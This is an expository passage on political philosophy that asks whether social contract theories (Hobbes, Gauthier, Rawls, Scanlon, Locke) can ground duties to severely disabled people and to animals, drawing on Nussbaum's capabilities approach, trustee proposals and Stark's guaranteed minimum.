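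LaChance Adams argues that contract theorists should value care because it makes people more independent. She cites psychological research in which babies securely attached to a carer later did better at tasks requiring self-reliance. This is a good reason to support parents, but not everyone who needs care will become independent. Kittay holds that people are entitled to care because each is "some mother's child". LaChance Adams objects that not all mothers are loving, though Kittay could reply that a child whose mother neglects her has as strong a claim to care as any other.

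Nussbaum thinks disabled people are entitled to more than care. Even Sesha, who will never vote or write, should have "a space in which to exchange love and enjoy light and sound". Many others can make more of their own choices with the right support.

### Why mutual gain makes this hardest

The problem is most serious for Hobbes and Gauthier, who derive duties from what each person gains by cooperating. Ada and Ben produced 100 sacks of grain together, compared with 10 and 40 alone. Suppose Cara also lives in the valley, needs 15 sacks a year and can't work. The three still produce 100, so Ada and Ben gain nothing by including her. Gauthier allows people to claim only a share of the gains they help to produce, so Cara can claim nothing. His proviso against making others worse off does not clearly help her, because he thinks people have reason to accept it in order to cooperate. In *Morals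 by Agreement*, Gauthier accepts that animals and people born with serious disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

A contractarian might suggest that Ada and Ben would insure themselves. If each had a 5% chance of becoming unable to work, they might well give up one sack a year to be sure of getting 20 if it happened. But Cara was born disabled, so she could never have bought this insurance. Ada and Ben might also insure any children they have, but that wouldn't protect a disabled orphan from the next valley. Or Ada might love Cara and demand food for her as part of the bargain, but then Cara would eat only as long as Ada cared about her.

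These replies show that self-interested people would probably support many disabled people. But the replies make Cara's claim depend on her connections to people who can produce grain. Most of us think Ada and Ben would wrong her if they let her starve, even if nobody loved her.

Locke avoids this difficulty because his law of nature requires people to help preserve others when their own survival is not at stake. Scanlon avoids it too, because Cara's need for food is a reason to reject a principle that would let her starve, even if she has nothing to offer.

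### Trustees, a thicker veil and a guaranteed minimum

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum argues that contract theorists confuse the people who choose society's principles with the people those principles are meant to benefit. Only people who can reason can take part in an agreement, but the agreement need not serve only them.

One way to separate the two is to appoint trustees. A trustee for Sesha could object to any principle that placed too heavy a burden on her, just as a guardian speaks for a child in court. This works well in Scanlon's theory, where what matters is the strength of a person's complaint. It would not help Cara in Gauthier's, because her trustee would have no more to bargain with than she does. The theorist also has to say who gets a trustee, and the agreement can't settle that, because the trustees must be appointed before it can begin.

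Rawls could instead extend the veil, so that the choosers do not know whether they are disabled. They would then want to provide for people who can't work. But if they also made the worst position as good as possible, taking health and care into account, they might have to keep spending on the most severely disabled person as long as it helped her at all. A country could spend another £1 million a year making one patient slightly more comfortable and have too little left for schools. Rawls avoids this by setting serious disability aside when he chooses his principles. He hoped people could deal with it later, but accepted that his theory might not cover every such question.

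Stark, who defended hypothetical consent, proposes a compromise in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice* (2007). Rawls imagines that the parties first choose principles of justice, then lift the veil a little and design a constitution. Stark would keep Rawls's assumption that everyone can cooperate while the parties choose the principles, but drop it when they design the constitution and set a guaranteed minimum. Knowing that they might be severely disabled, they would set a minimum that also met the needs of disabled people.

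This gives disabled people a constitutional right that does not depend on anybody's affection. It also limits the cost, because a minimum can be generous without being the highest possible. But Iris benefits from a principle that makes the income of the lowest-paid workers as high as possible, while Jean, if she can't work, is guaranteed only the minimum. A defender of Stark could say that the difference principle is about how to share what people produce together, so it can reasonably apply only to those who take part. That may be fair for luxuries, but it is harder to accept if it means that disabled people have no say in choosing the main principles of their society and are considered only afterwards.

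Nussbaum prefers to start from a list of *capabilities*, things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy, forming friendships and playing. A just society brings each person up to a decent level of each, whatever they can contribute. Her theory directly implies that Jean needs more money than Iris. But Nussbaum also has to decide what belongs on the list and how much is enough, and people with different religions will disagree. She hopes they can support the list for different reasons, as Rawls hoped they could support his principles. So agreement still matters in her theory, but people's claims do not come from it.

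### Animals

Nussbaum applies the same approach to animals. Rawls thought that cruelty to animals is wrong, but that people owe them compassion rather than justice. Nussbaum answers that someone who torments a dog wrongs the dog, and that its claim to justice does not depend on whether it could make or keep an agreement.

Some philosophers have tried to include animals in the contract. Mark Rowlands argues that people behind the veil should not know what species they belong to, since nobody deserves to be human any more than they deserve to be talented. Scanlon considers giving animals trustees to represent them, but leaves open whether we should. A trustee for a hen in a cage too small to turn round in could easily justify objecting to the cage, since the hen suffers all her life so that eggs can cost a few pence less.

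It would be much harder to find terms for animals that eat one another. A gazelle's trustee would ask for protection from lions, which a lion's trustee could not accept. Animals also can't keep to any terms we set. That matters a great deal if justice is a scheme of cooperation, but much less if the question is only how people may treat animals, since we already have duties to babies, who can't keep agreements either. The case against the cage is that it hurts the hen badly for very little benefit, and the hen would have that complaint even without a trustee to express it.
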